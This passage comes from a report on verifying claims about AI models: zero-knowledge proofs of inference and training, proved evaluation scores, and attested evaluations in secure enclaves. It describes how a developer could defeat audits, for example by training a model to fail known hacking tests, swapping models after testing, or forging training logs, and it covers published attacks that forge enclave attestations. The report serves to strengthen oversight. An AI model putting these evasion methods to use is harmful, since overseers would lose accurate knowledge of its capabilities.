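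Statistical fingerprints take even less computation. In *TOPLOC*, the provider encodes some of the largest values from the model's last layer in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token reply. The checker runs the same text through its own copy of the model and checks whether the values match, allowing for rounding differences between chips. This is faster than generating the reply because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them together. In the developers' tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

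Another method, DiFR, can give the provider and the checker the same random seed, so they should choose nearly the same words. According to Song, it almost perfectly distinguishes the original model from a version rounded to 4 bits. Both DiFR and TOPLOC work with ordinary floating-point models, so the provider doesn't have to build or serve an integer version.

But the checker needs the weights and the full text, including any hidden instructions. An inspector whom Tarn had allowed to hold a copy of B, or a Tarn engineer with permission to load it, could use a fingerprint to find out whether customers were really getting B. Neither could give the result to a journalist as evidence, because the journalist couldn't repeat the check. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem, which is the main reason to use one even though it takes much more computation.

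### Closed models, long reasoning and tools

All the models in the table have openly published weights and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on one of Meta's models. In *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, Constantin (2026) described the release as "intermediate progress", which seems fair.

Long token sequences are a serious difficulty for these proofs. A model that reasons at length or works as an agent can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task, but FlashProve was tested only up to 1,024 tokens and Sable up to 16,384. Solberg's 96-gigabyte GPU ran out of memory at about 32,000 tokens.

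Even with more memory, long sequences would be slow to prove, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens, but 398 seconds to prove the same number of tokens as one sequence of 16,384. If the pattern continued, a sequence of 262,144 tokens would take about 15 hours on one GPU, and one of a million tokens would take more than nine days. These are rough extrapolations for a 32-billion-parameter model, and a larger model would take longer.

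Companies usually hide part of what their models write. A Sable verifier has to see the complete text, including the company's instructions and all the model's reasoning. Song's statement can keep the instructions and reasoning hidden, but nobody has yet proved a complete reply this way from a model near the size of the leading ones. Song lists models of 30 billion parameters and more as future work.

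Proofs are also harder to use when a model calls tools. An agent trying to break into a computer writes a command, reads the result and writes another, and may continue for hours. Sable's statement covers one prompt and one unbroken reply, so every step would need its own proof, with everything that had happened so far as the prompt. Song's statement allows for tool calls within a conversation but explicitly leaves out whether the tools' results are true. A proof could then show that B wrote certain commands after seeing certain output, but not that the target computer really produced that output. In a hacking test, that usually determines whether the attack worked.

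Identifying which model a service is running is a more modest goal. A report on *AViD Workshop 2026* from the research organisation FAR.AI describes it as achievable with current methods and commercially useful. It would tell an auditor whether the model in use was the one outside testers had evaluated, and it would help developers detect tampering by their own staff. The 2026 systems support that view for short texts and occasional checks. A company could afford to prove a small random share of its replies, and these checks would soon detect a wholesale switch to a different model. The company would still have to serve a version of the model that its prover can handle, and current provers that keep weights secret have handled only short texts or small models.

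## Proving evaluation results and facts about training

Ruth's log contains 200 results, but Tarn's policy depends on the total, which is 61. To prove a total, Tarn has to prove many answers from the same weights and show that it counted them correctly.

### From proved answers to a proved score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, worked out how to do this for almost any kind of model. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that a reader can check without talking to the prover.) Applied to B, their method has five steps:

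1. Tarn converts B into a standard file format, and a software tool turns the file into the fixed series of calculations that the proofs will cover. The tool also produces a key for making proofs and a much smaller key for checking them.
2. Tarn runs B on the 200 tasks in the ordinary way and saves each prompt with its answer.
3. For each pair, Tarn proves that weights with a certain hash turn this prompt into this answer. All 200 proofs contain the same hash.
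4. Tarn combines the proofs into one package and publishes it with the score.
5. Months later, a customer who doubts an answer from Tarn's service sends it back with the prompt. Tarn must then prove that weights with the same hash produce that answer. If it can't, it has failed the challenge.

The simplest package contains all the answers and their proofs. Anyone can recount the score and look for problems the company never meant to test. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that does much better on white and male faces, which its overall accuracy doesn't show. But publishing such a package would reveal B's 61 working attacks, and competitors could use the answers to train an imitation of B.

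Tarn could avoid this by making one more proof, with the 200 answers and their proofs as its secret input. It would show only that the 200 proofs are valid and contain the same hash, and that 61 of the answers are successes. This takes extra computation, and somebody has to inspect the counting program, because a mistake in it would produce a valid proof of the wrong score.

In 2024 the method worked only for very small models. These are some of the costs that South and colleagues measured for a single proof:

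| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of the proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 715 kB |
| Random forest (a set of decision trees) | 80 | 2.9 s | 0.02 s | 276 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older kind of language model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
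| nanoGPT (a tiny language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

The nanoGPT proof took 46 minutes for one token. At that rate, an evaluation with 200 one-token answers would have taken more than six days on one machine. The size of the proving key was an even tighter limit, because the prover has to hold the key in memory. The 2026 systems can prove thousands of tokens from far larger models in a minute or two, so the time needed to prove a score now depends mostly on the number of test questions.

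### One answer or a fair sample

One proved answer is enough to show that a model can do something. If B's answer to task 17 is a working attack and the prompt didn't reveal the attack, it makes no difference how many other prompts Tarn tried first.

Ruth's claim about the score is almost as simple. Tarn's policy forbids selling a model that solves more than 40 of these 200 tasks, so 41 proved successes would show that B is over the limit. Nobody would need to see the other 159 results. To show that B is within the limit, Tarn would have to prove at least 160 failures.

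A claim that a model *rarely* does something needs a fair sample. Suppose Tarn says that B complies with at most 1% of harmful requests. An inspector draws 200 prompts at random from a large collection of such requests, fixes the list before seeing any answers, and finds that B complies with 12. If the true rate were 1%, the expected number would be 2, and the chance of 12 or more would be

Σ<sub>k≥12</sub> C(200, k) · 0.01<sup>k</sup> · 0.99<sup>200−k</sup> ≈ 0.000001

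where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 200. A one-in-a-million result is strong evidence that Tarn's figure is wrong.

Now suppose a critic runs 20,000 prompts and publishes 12 failures. If Tarn's claim is true and the failure rate is exactly 1%, the critic should expect about 200 failures, so finding 12 to publish is easy. Even a model that failed once in a thousand prompts would produce about 20. Even if all 12 proofs are valid, they provide almost no information about the failure rate unless the critic also accounts for the other 19,988 prompts.

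Tarn can also cherry-pick prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 13% chance of getting through 200 random prompts without a failure. If Tarn tried eight different sets of 200, it could expect about one set with no failures, and it could publish proofs for that set alone. A reader can rule this out only if someone other than Tarn chose the prompts, or if Tarn committed to the list before running them and could not have committed to several lists and revealed only one.

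The prompts also have to be representative of the population the claim covers. If the inspector had picked the 200 hardest requests in the collection, 12 failures would not contradict a claim about the whole collection.

### When the company knows the test

Fixing the questions early prevents people from choosing them to suit the answers. But if the company sees the questions while it can still change the model, it could tune the model to do well on them.

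*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines schemes in which a company proves to an auditor that a secret model is accurate, fair or protective of privacy. The cryptography is sound, so the committed model really did get the stated result on the stated data. The potentially serious weakness is their assumption that the model will do about as well on new data.

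The main example is an insurer that saves money by denying claims. An auditor requires high accuracy on a set of test cases, which the insurer knows in advance. The insurer builds a training set from the test cases with their correct answers, surrounded by nearly identical cases with the answer "deny". A model trained on this data learns to answer the test cases correctly and to deny almost everything else. The insurer then commits to the model and passes the audit with a valid proof.

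In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data from the same source. The same approach made unfair models look fair. These models treated men and women almost identically in the audit data but almost as differently as possible afterwards. Most of these models were decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Neural networks were harder to manipulate, but one trained on US employment data averaged 88.8% on the audit data and 69.8% on new data over ten runs.

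Proving more about the training does not stop the attack. The insurer runs the training algorithm honestly, so it could prove that too. An auditor might ask for a statistical comparison of the training data and the audit data, but the insurer can pass that test by adding more copies of the audit cases until the two sets look alike. In Luck and colleagues' experiments, two standard tests detected none of the forged datasets.

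Luck and colleagues reviewed nine earlier schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Some of these let the company supply the test data. Others would be safe with fresh data, but their designers suggested using public datasets or did not say when the company would see the questions.

The experiments didn't include large language models, but Tarn would have a simpler way to produce a misleading result. Tarn wrote the 200 hacking tasks itself, so it could train B to refuse or fail those tasks without reducing B's other hacking abilities. A proved score of 15 out of 200 would then be correct but would badly understate B's hacking ability.

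### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues propose a fix in which the company commits to its model before the auditor draws fresh test questions at random. The company then proves its result on those questions, and it cannot adapt the model to them because it has already committed.

They also calculate how many questions the auditor needs. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and passes any model whose measured rate is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for bad luck. With n questions, the chance of failing a model that meets the target is at most

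2e<sup>−2nδ²</sup>

The same limit applies to the chance of passing a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ. With 10,000 questions and a margin of 2 percentage points, both chances are below one in a thousand. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many questions, or 40,000.

This formula works for any error rate, but it requires more prompts than necessary when failures are rare. If Tarn claims a failure rate of 1% and passes a test with 40,000 prompts, the formula guarantees only that the true rate is at most 3%. An auditor who accepts only a perfect result can get a stronger guarantee from far fewer prompts. A model that fails more than 1% of the time has less than one chance in a thousand of completing 688 random prompts without a failure. However, many good models would also fail this stricter test. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would fail it about 97% of the time.

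Good test questions are a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing. A proof of 4,096 tokens from a mid-sized model costs about six cents, so 10,000 proofs would cost roughly $640. The company would need a prover that hides the weights, which Sable does not. But experts write hacking tasks by hand, and Tarn has only 200. With 200 questions, the same level of confidence requires a margin of 14 points, so B could pass with a true rate as much as 28 points above the target. Tarn's test can establish how B does on those 200 tasks, but it gives only a rough estimate of how good B is at hacking in general.

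An auditor also can't reliably reuse questions, because the company normally sees them when it makes the proofs. The auditor can keep writing new ones, test the model on real customers' requests, or use multi-party computation to hide the questions from the company. Luck and colleagues mention these options but leave comparing them to others.

### How the company runs and scores the test

An evaluation's result depends on how testers run the model, and a weak setup can make a dangerous model look harmless. If B has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. The prompt, tools, time limit and length of reasoning can matter just as much as the number of attempts. Testers call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation".

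A proof of a failure shows only that B failed under one set of conditions, so Tarn's 160 proved failures would be weaker evidence of safety than 41 proved successes would be of danger. A careful auditor would specify the prompts, tools and number of attempts in the public statement. Even then, a low score shows only what that auditor's methods could elicit from B.

Scoring can also be hard to prove. If the answers are multiple-choice, the proof only has to compare each one with a list. But South and colleagues also tried HumanEval, a set of programming problems scored by running the code the model wrote. Readers can run the code themselves if it is public, but a company that wants to hide it has to prove that the code ran correctly and passed the tests, which is much harder. Ruth's tasks are harder still, because an attack succeeds only if it breaks into another computer.

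Many evaluations use a second language model, often called a judge, to decide whether an answer is harmful or correct. If the answers are public and the judge is an openly published model, readers can repeat the scoring. If the answers are secret, Tarn has to prove the judge's computation as well as B's, and for a judge as large as B this could double the computation needed for the proof. The judge's weights and instructions must also be fixed in advance, or Tarn could try several judges and keep the most lenient.

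A valid proof about the judge doesn't mean its decisions are right. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as harmful, a model that never complies with a harmful request will still appear to fail about 4 times in 200. A judge that misses half of the real failures will halve the apparent failure rate. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including those on answers it passed.

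### Is the tested model the one in use?

South and colleagues compare swapping models between testing and sale to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars behaved differently during emissions tests. In their example, a company gives a model safety training that somewhat reduces its performance, publishes the safety results, and then serves the version without that training.

The customer's challenge, the last step of their method, guards against this. Tarn can send the answer immediately and make the proof only if somebody asks for it, so most answers need no proof. A customer could pay for each challenge and get a reward if Tarn fails it. If Tarn served B to 10% of its customers and the tested model to the rest, 44 challenges on randomly chosen answers would have a 99% chance of including at least one from B.

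A successful challenge shows that the committed model *can* produce the answer, but South and colleagues acknowledge that another model might have produced it at the time. Short answers are the weakest evidence, since two very different models will both reply "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. If the model samples its words at random, the company also has to fix the random seed before the model answers. Otherwise, the company could search for a seed that makes the committed model give the same answer.

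The same weights can also behave very differently under different instructions. Tarn could test B with hidden instructions to refuse all hacking requests, then sell it without them. The hash would match and every proof would be valid. To rule this out, the statement has to fix the instructions Tarn places before the user's words and any filters it applies to the answers.

A matching hash doesn't show that the model is as large as the company says, either. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes how a company could advertise a large model but run only the calculations of a small one. The company puts the small model's weights inside the large architecture and fills the rest with numbers that have almost no effect. Some layers, for example, pass their input on unchanged. The company can then skip the useless calculations when it answers customers, and still prove that the advertised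 architecture gives those answers with the committed weights.

This would not help Tarn hide B's hacking score, because customers would still get the model that the auditor tested. It would matter if a law applied only to models above a certain size, or if customers paid more for a larger model. Proofs of B's answers also would not support a claim that B is only a lightly adjusted version of A, because they cover only B's weights.

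### What a proof of training states

Proofs about B's behaviour don't show how Tarn produced B. Ruth believes that Tarn trained checkpoint A further on hacking exercises, and a different kind of proof could in principle show this.

Garg, Goel and colleagues gave the first practical version in 2023, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. The company commits to a dataset and a finished model, then proves that running a stated training algorithm on that dataset produces that model, without revealing the dataset or the model. They suggest using the proof to answer an accusation of theft, like the one against Huawei.

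Training consists of many small corrections to a model's weights. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and predicts w·x for the input x. If w is 2 and x is 3, the model predicts 6. Suppose the right answer is 9. A common measure of the error is (w·x − 9)<sup>2</sup>, and its slope with respect to w is 2·(6 − 9)·3 = −18. The training algorithm moves the weight slightly against the slope. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 2 + 0.01·18 = 2.18, and the prediction improves to 6.54.

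To prove this step, the company commits to the old weight, the example and the new weight, and proves that the rule connects them. The next step has to start from the committed 2.18. A full proof is a chain of such steps from the starting weights to the finished model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving inference, because training runs for a long time and often uses random choices, and each step depends on the ones before it.

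### How far proofs of training have come

Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple model, with about a thousand weights. Training on the 4-gigabyte dataset of 262,144 records took about one second. The proof took 518 seconds, plus 3,690 seconds of data checks that the company could reuse for other models. An earlier attempt with general-purpose tools had run out of memory on just 2,000 records.

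Later systems reached larger models by proving one training step at a time. According to the comparison in *zkLLMPoT*, Kaizen (2024) takes 882 seconds per step for an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take about ten days to prove. ZkAudit (2024) takes 328 seconds per step for a model with 3.5 million parameters.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that VeriLoRA can prove one step of fine-tuning for a 13-billion-parameter language model in about 250 seconds. VeriLoRA covers LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the main weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. If Tarn had used LoRA to make B from A in 10,000 steps, proving them all would take one GPU about a month, which is slow but not unreasonable. Proving a large model's original training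 this way is not feasible, because each step involves far more computation.

Like most proofs of inference, these proofs cover a whole-number version of the calculation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for inference but not for training, where the proof is meant to show what the company's chips actually did.

They propose a different design, in which the company commits to its data, code and starting weights before training and publishes hashes of intermediate results as it goes. Devices on the network record hashes of the traffic between machines, so that the company can't invent the whole record afterwards. An auditor then picks steps at random, and the company reruns each one and proves in zero knowledge that the results match the hashes.

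Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, not counting the proofs. Nobody has built the system. The team expected a working version to take about three years from June 2026, and lists thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning, which are both important in the leading models.

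*zkLLMPoT*, published in October 2026, avoids the difficulty by proving how well a finished checkpoint predicts texts chosen by the auditor. It doesn't prove any training steps, although its name stands for "proof of training". The company commits to the checkpoint before the auditor chooses the texts, and the auditor can also ask for a comparison with an earlier committed checkpoint. If Tarn proved that B predicts hacking manuals much better than A does, this would suggest that it had trained B on similar material, but it would not show which material or when. Because Tarn would have committed to B before the texts were chosen, as Luck and colleagues recommend, it could not adjust B to suit them.

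For 512 tokens, *zkLLMPoT* reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes about half an hour at 13 billion parameters, but the company does it only once per checkpoint.

The developers got these figures by timing the main operations separately on made-up numbers of the right dimensions and adding up the results, rather than by timing a complete proof. They estimated some of the timings from measurements at other sizes. A complete proof of a real 13-billion-parameter checkpoint might take longer. *zkLLMPoT* is faster than Kaizen, but this means little because *zkLLMPoT* proves one forward run of the model instead of a training step.

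*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. A program running alongside the training records a signed fingerprint of the weights, the data and the training state at every step, and a checker replays a few steps chosen at random. For a model with about 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long with the program running. The practical version relies on the company being unable to forge the recording program's behaviour, even though the program runs on the company's own machines. Its designers protect it by scrambling its code, which gives a much weaker guarantee than a zero-knowledge proof.

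### Proving that data was not used

Proving that a company used a document in training is easier than proving that it did not. If Tarn has committed to its training data with a Merkle tree and proved that B came from that data, it can open one leaf to show that the data included a certain hacking manual. *ZKPROV* (2025) does something similar for whole datasets by linking a fine-tuned model's answer to a dataset that an authority has signed, without revealing the data or the weights.

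To show that the manual was *not* included, Tarn has to account for every document. For exact copies, Tarn can do this efficiently by sorting the documents by their hashes before building the tree and proving that they are in order. It then opens the two neighbouring leaves whose hashes fall on either side of the manual's hash. Since the leaves are sorted and nothing lies between these two, the manual is not in the tree.

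To exclude near-copies, translations and summaries as well, Tarn would have to prove that it had searched the whole dataset with a similarity test. ZkAudit allows this in principle, because an auditor can request any calculation on the committed data, but the amount of computation grows with the size of the dataset. Even a perfect search would miss indirect use, for example if Tarn had trained B on exercises written by another model that had been given the manual, or had started from weights that already contained what the manual teaches.

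The record also has to be complete. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a company can take a model it trained on a certain example and construct a false training log that omits it. This works because each training step averages over many examples, and a different selection can sometimes produce almost the same change in the weights. If the checker allows small rounding differences, the false log may pass. Exact proofs leave much less room for this, as do commitments the company makes during training instead of after an accusation.

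Liu and Sharma's record covers every step, so if the company publishes the finished weights and the test questions, an outsider can check that those questions were not in the training data, even if the rest of the data stays secret. The check compares hashes of passages, so it would miss a reworded question.

Outsiders sometimes query a model to try to find out what it was trained on. In a membership inference test, they check whether the model predicts a certain text suspiciously well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this cannot prove that the company used the text. The tester would have to know how often the test gives a false alarm, which depends on how the same model would behave if it had been trained without that text. Nobody outside the company can retrain a large model to find out.

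Someone who prepares in advance has sounder methods. Zhang and colleagues recommend canaries, which are random strings that a document's owner inserts before anyone trains on it. Suppose Ruth had put a random 20-digit number into the file of test tasks and timestamped a commitment to it. If B later completed the number correctly from a few words of context, it could not have guessed the number and must have learned from some copy of the file. Ruth would need only a customer's access to B to run this test, and other people could repeat it. If B failed to complete the number, that would not show that the file was absent from its training data, because models cannot reproduce most of the text they are trained on.

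## Evaluations run inside secure hardware

Tarn could instead test B inside a secure enclave, a part of a chip that keeps code and data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read them. The chip signs an attestation, a statement of which software is running inside the enclave. An outsider who trusts the chip can then believe the test result without seeing B's weights. The chip runs the model almost as it normally would, so this takes far less computing than a zero-knowledge proof. But the guarantee depends on the hardware being secure, and researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of such enclaves.

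### An attested evaluation step by step

Suppose a regulator has heard from Ruth and wants to test B on 200 new hacking tasks. Tarn won't hand over the weights, and the regulator doesn't want Tarn to see the tasks, because Tarn could then train its next model on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep both the weights and the tasks private.

The chipmaker burns secret numbers into each chip during manufacture. The chip derives a signing key from these numbers, and the key never leaves the chip. The chipmaker also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip creates a new, separate key each time an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.

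The enclave's software then loads in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that will run the test. Before each layer hands over control, it hashes the next one, which engineers call measurement. The attestation contains these hashes, the chip's signature, and a public key that the enclave has just generated. Only that enclave can decrypt what people encrypt with the key.

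The regulator can't tell from a hash what the software does. The software's developers therefore publish the source code and arrange the build so that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file, and so the same hash. The regulator can compile it itself or rely on others, since one honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. Somebody also has to read the source, because a genuine enclave will run bad software too. For example, if the operating system allowed remote logins, an administrator could log in after the attestation and copy the tasks.

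Tarn and the regulator each check the attestation before sending anything. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks. The signature must trace back to the maker's certificate, the hashes must match the approved software, and the attestation must include a random number the checker has just supplied. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation.

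Tarn now encrypts B's weights for the enclave, and the regulator does the same with the tasks. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test, but only with code that both sides have approved. Approving the code is difficult if it is secret. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

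Finally, the enclave outputs the result the two sides agreed to release, such as "61 of 200", and shuts down. Whoever rented the machine could have switched the enclave off at any point but had no other special power over it.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends this to the model that customers use. An enclave signs the result along with hashes of the model, the test code and the tasks, and publishes the signed record in a public log. The company then also serves customers from enclaves. Each answer comes with an attestation that the hash of the model behind it matches the one in the log, so Tarn could not test A and secretly sell B.

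The same design can link a model to a rounded copy of it, even though their hashes have no visible relation. The company loads the full model into an enclave, which rounds the weights and signs the hashes of both versions. Outsiders can then accept that the rounded copy came from the original without having either.

Tarn could still load A and call it B. The regulator would see only the hash of the weights, so it would need to learn B's hash from another source, such as a Tarn engineer who had written it down.

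### The trials so far

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small trial of this approach, run in 2024 by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The trial used an Nvidia H100 GPU and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, an openly published model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure together, but neither risked a real secret, and the researcher could see the model's architecture.

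Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. They ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), news summaries (XSum) and replies to toxic messages (ToxicChat). To fit the model into memory, they rounded its weights to 4 bits. The rounded model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the unrounded model on an ordinary GPU. It gave toxic replies to 2.4% of the ToxicChat prompts, compared with 2.6% for the unrounded model, a difference of one reply in 500.

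The prototype produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU, and would take about nine minutes to give a 1,000-token answer. Schnabl and colleagues report that 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on the GPU, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $5.80 in the enclave. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They put the figure at 21.7, but that compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. Most of the increase came from doing without a GPU, since the enclave only roughly doubled the price of using an ordinary processor.

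The most important trial so far tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights are secret. Google announced the trial on 27 August 2026 in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). The model ran in Google's cloud on one H100 GPU and an Intel processor with TDX, Intel's enclave technology for whole virtual machines. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed before, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

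According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's replies, and the testers could not see the weights. Because the prompts stay hidden from the developer, an auditor could reuse them on the next model, which would solve a problem that zero-knowledge proofs leave open.

Google had several roles in this trial. It owns the model and the cloud, and half of the 30 authors of *Double Blind Evals* list Google as an affiliation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses that make Google's position more important:

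- Gemini relies on some proprietary code that Google could not easily replace with public libraries. AVERI could not inspect all of it and agreed to go ahead anyway.
- The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders cannot reproduce the finished builds because each one needs Google's private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

AVERI therefore had to trust the company it was testing on the points that the hardware is meant to verify. That may be acceptable when both sides want to keep test questions from leaking by accident, but much less so if a regulator suspects the company of cheating. Trask and colleagues also report no scores, so the trial shows that the procedure works but not how safe the model is. AVERI's staff judged the replies themselves, so no attestation covers the marking.

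### Speed on current hardware

Trask and colleagues say their enclave's overhead is below 5%. They took the figure from a 2023 Nvidia post and did not measure it in the trial.

Better measurements exist for newer chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same machine with the protection switched on and off. The protection slowed inference by about 1 to 3% with good settings, but by 30 to 40% in some configurations with standard software, mostly because of settings that an engineer can change. The delay arises when data or commands pass between chips, since the hardware has to encrypt them; the calculations themselves took no longer. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13% slower because the GPUs exchange so much data.

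The largest model in these tests had 397 billion parameters and ran on eight GPUs in one machine. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, and they assumed the hardware was secure. Neither they nor Trask and colleagues have tried using several machines, which the biggest models need.

### What the parties have to trust

The regulator first has to trust the chip maker. Intel or AMD certifies the processor's key, and Nvidia certifies the GPU's. If one of these companies mishandled its certification keys, someone could make a fake chip look genuine.

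The lowest layers of software, which run on the processor itself, are secret too, and nobody outside the maker can rebuild them from source. Trask and colleagues point out that the attestation includes their version numbers, so the regulator can refuse an outdated version. These layers are also the same for every customer, which makes it hard to plant a backdoor aimed at only one of them.

The approved code can have mistakes. A flaw in the operating system could let an intruder change the test while it runs, and the attestation would still show the hashes from when the software loaded. Bicakci adds that attestation shows only that the declared model processed the declared input, not that its output was good. In Ruth's case, it would not reveal unfair tasks or a weak effort by the testers to bring out B's full ability.

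Recent attacks suggest that whoever controls the machine can sometimes defeat an enclave alone, although Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to do so.

### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The first two worked only on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail, published in October, also worked on the current type. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the attack extracted the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can run an AI model without any protection and still produce an attestation that passes the checks, including those for Nvidia's GPUs.

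Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist someone with physical access to the machine. Intel said in its official notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the new research did not change this position. Schneier answered in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to guard against. For evaluations, Schneier is right, because a company that tests its own model in its own building has unlimited physical access.

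Many researchers nevertheless accept the makers' position in their designs. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting to properties of large generative models, trusts Intel's and Nvidia's hardware and excludes physical attacks from its threat model.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that makes some writes to memory disappear. The memory is encrypted, but the processor cannot check that it is up to date, so it goes on using old data. On Intel TDX, the technology in the Gemini trial, the team could make a malicious virtual machine present the attestation of a trusted one. The parts for the attack cost $159. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the attacker must already control the server's software and needs only brief physical access to the machine. De Meulemeester and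 colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a technician, someone who handled the hardware during delivery, or a government with the power to demand access.

Other attacks do not require tampering with the memory. *Mior*, which became public in November, lets a malicious host forge attestations on a current AMD server processor. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own page, calls it a software-only attack. The attacker must control the server's basic software and a device such as a graphics card, which every AI server has. AMD cannot call this attack out of scope, because it tells customers they need not trust the host's software. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), AMD has prepared fixes, but the complete update for *Mior* was due to reach server makers only in December. A second attack, *Skyfall*, can read secrets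 such as encryption keys from a protected virtual machine.

A patch doesn't help once a chip's root secret has leaked. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack that extracts this secret from an older generation of AMD server chips. Each chip's signing keys are derived from the secret, so anyone who has it can forge that chip's attestations. The verifier would have to stop trusting the chip.

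Another problem is that an attestation identifies the software in an enclave but not the location of the machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research in which a user checks an honest server but then sends data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A regulator could reveal its secret tasks this way even if the enclave it had checked was sound.

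Enclaves are still useful despite these results, because breaking one takes skill and deliberate fraud, and many companies that would slant a report would not do that. The regulator can also make fraud harder by putting the machine in a building that Tarn doesn't control, with inspectors watching the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' chips, so that a cheat would have to break them all. But each extra machine adds a place from which the weights or tasks could leak, since breaking any one enclave could expose them.

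Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more thorough answer. They would seal the AI chip, its memory and a second processor in an enclosure that erases the secret keys if anyone tries to open it. The second processor, whose design would be public, would check what the AI chip does. They want the system to withstand attacks even by governments, but concede that several technical problems remain and that early versions might have to compromise on security.

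### Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs compared

| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | About 1 to 3% more for well-configured inference | 41 to 50 times the original run for Sable |
| Largest model tested | 397 billion parameters, in a test of speed | 32.5 billion for a complete reply (Sable), 400.7 billion for single tokens (FlashProve) |
| Version of the model | The one customers use, if it fits the hardware | Usually an integer version |
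| Where the secret weights go | Into the enclave, perhaps in another company's building | Nowhere, since the owner makes the proof |
| What outsiders rely on | The chip maker, the approved code and an untampered machine | The mathematics and the code that checks the proof |

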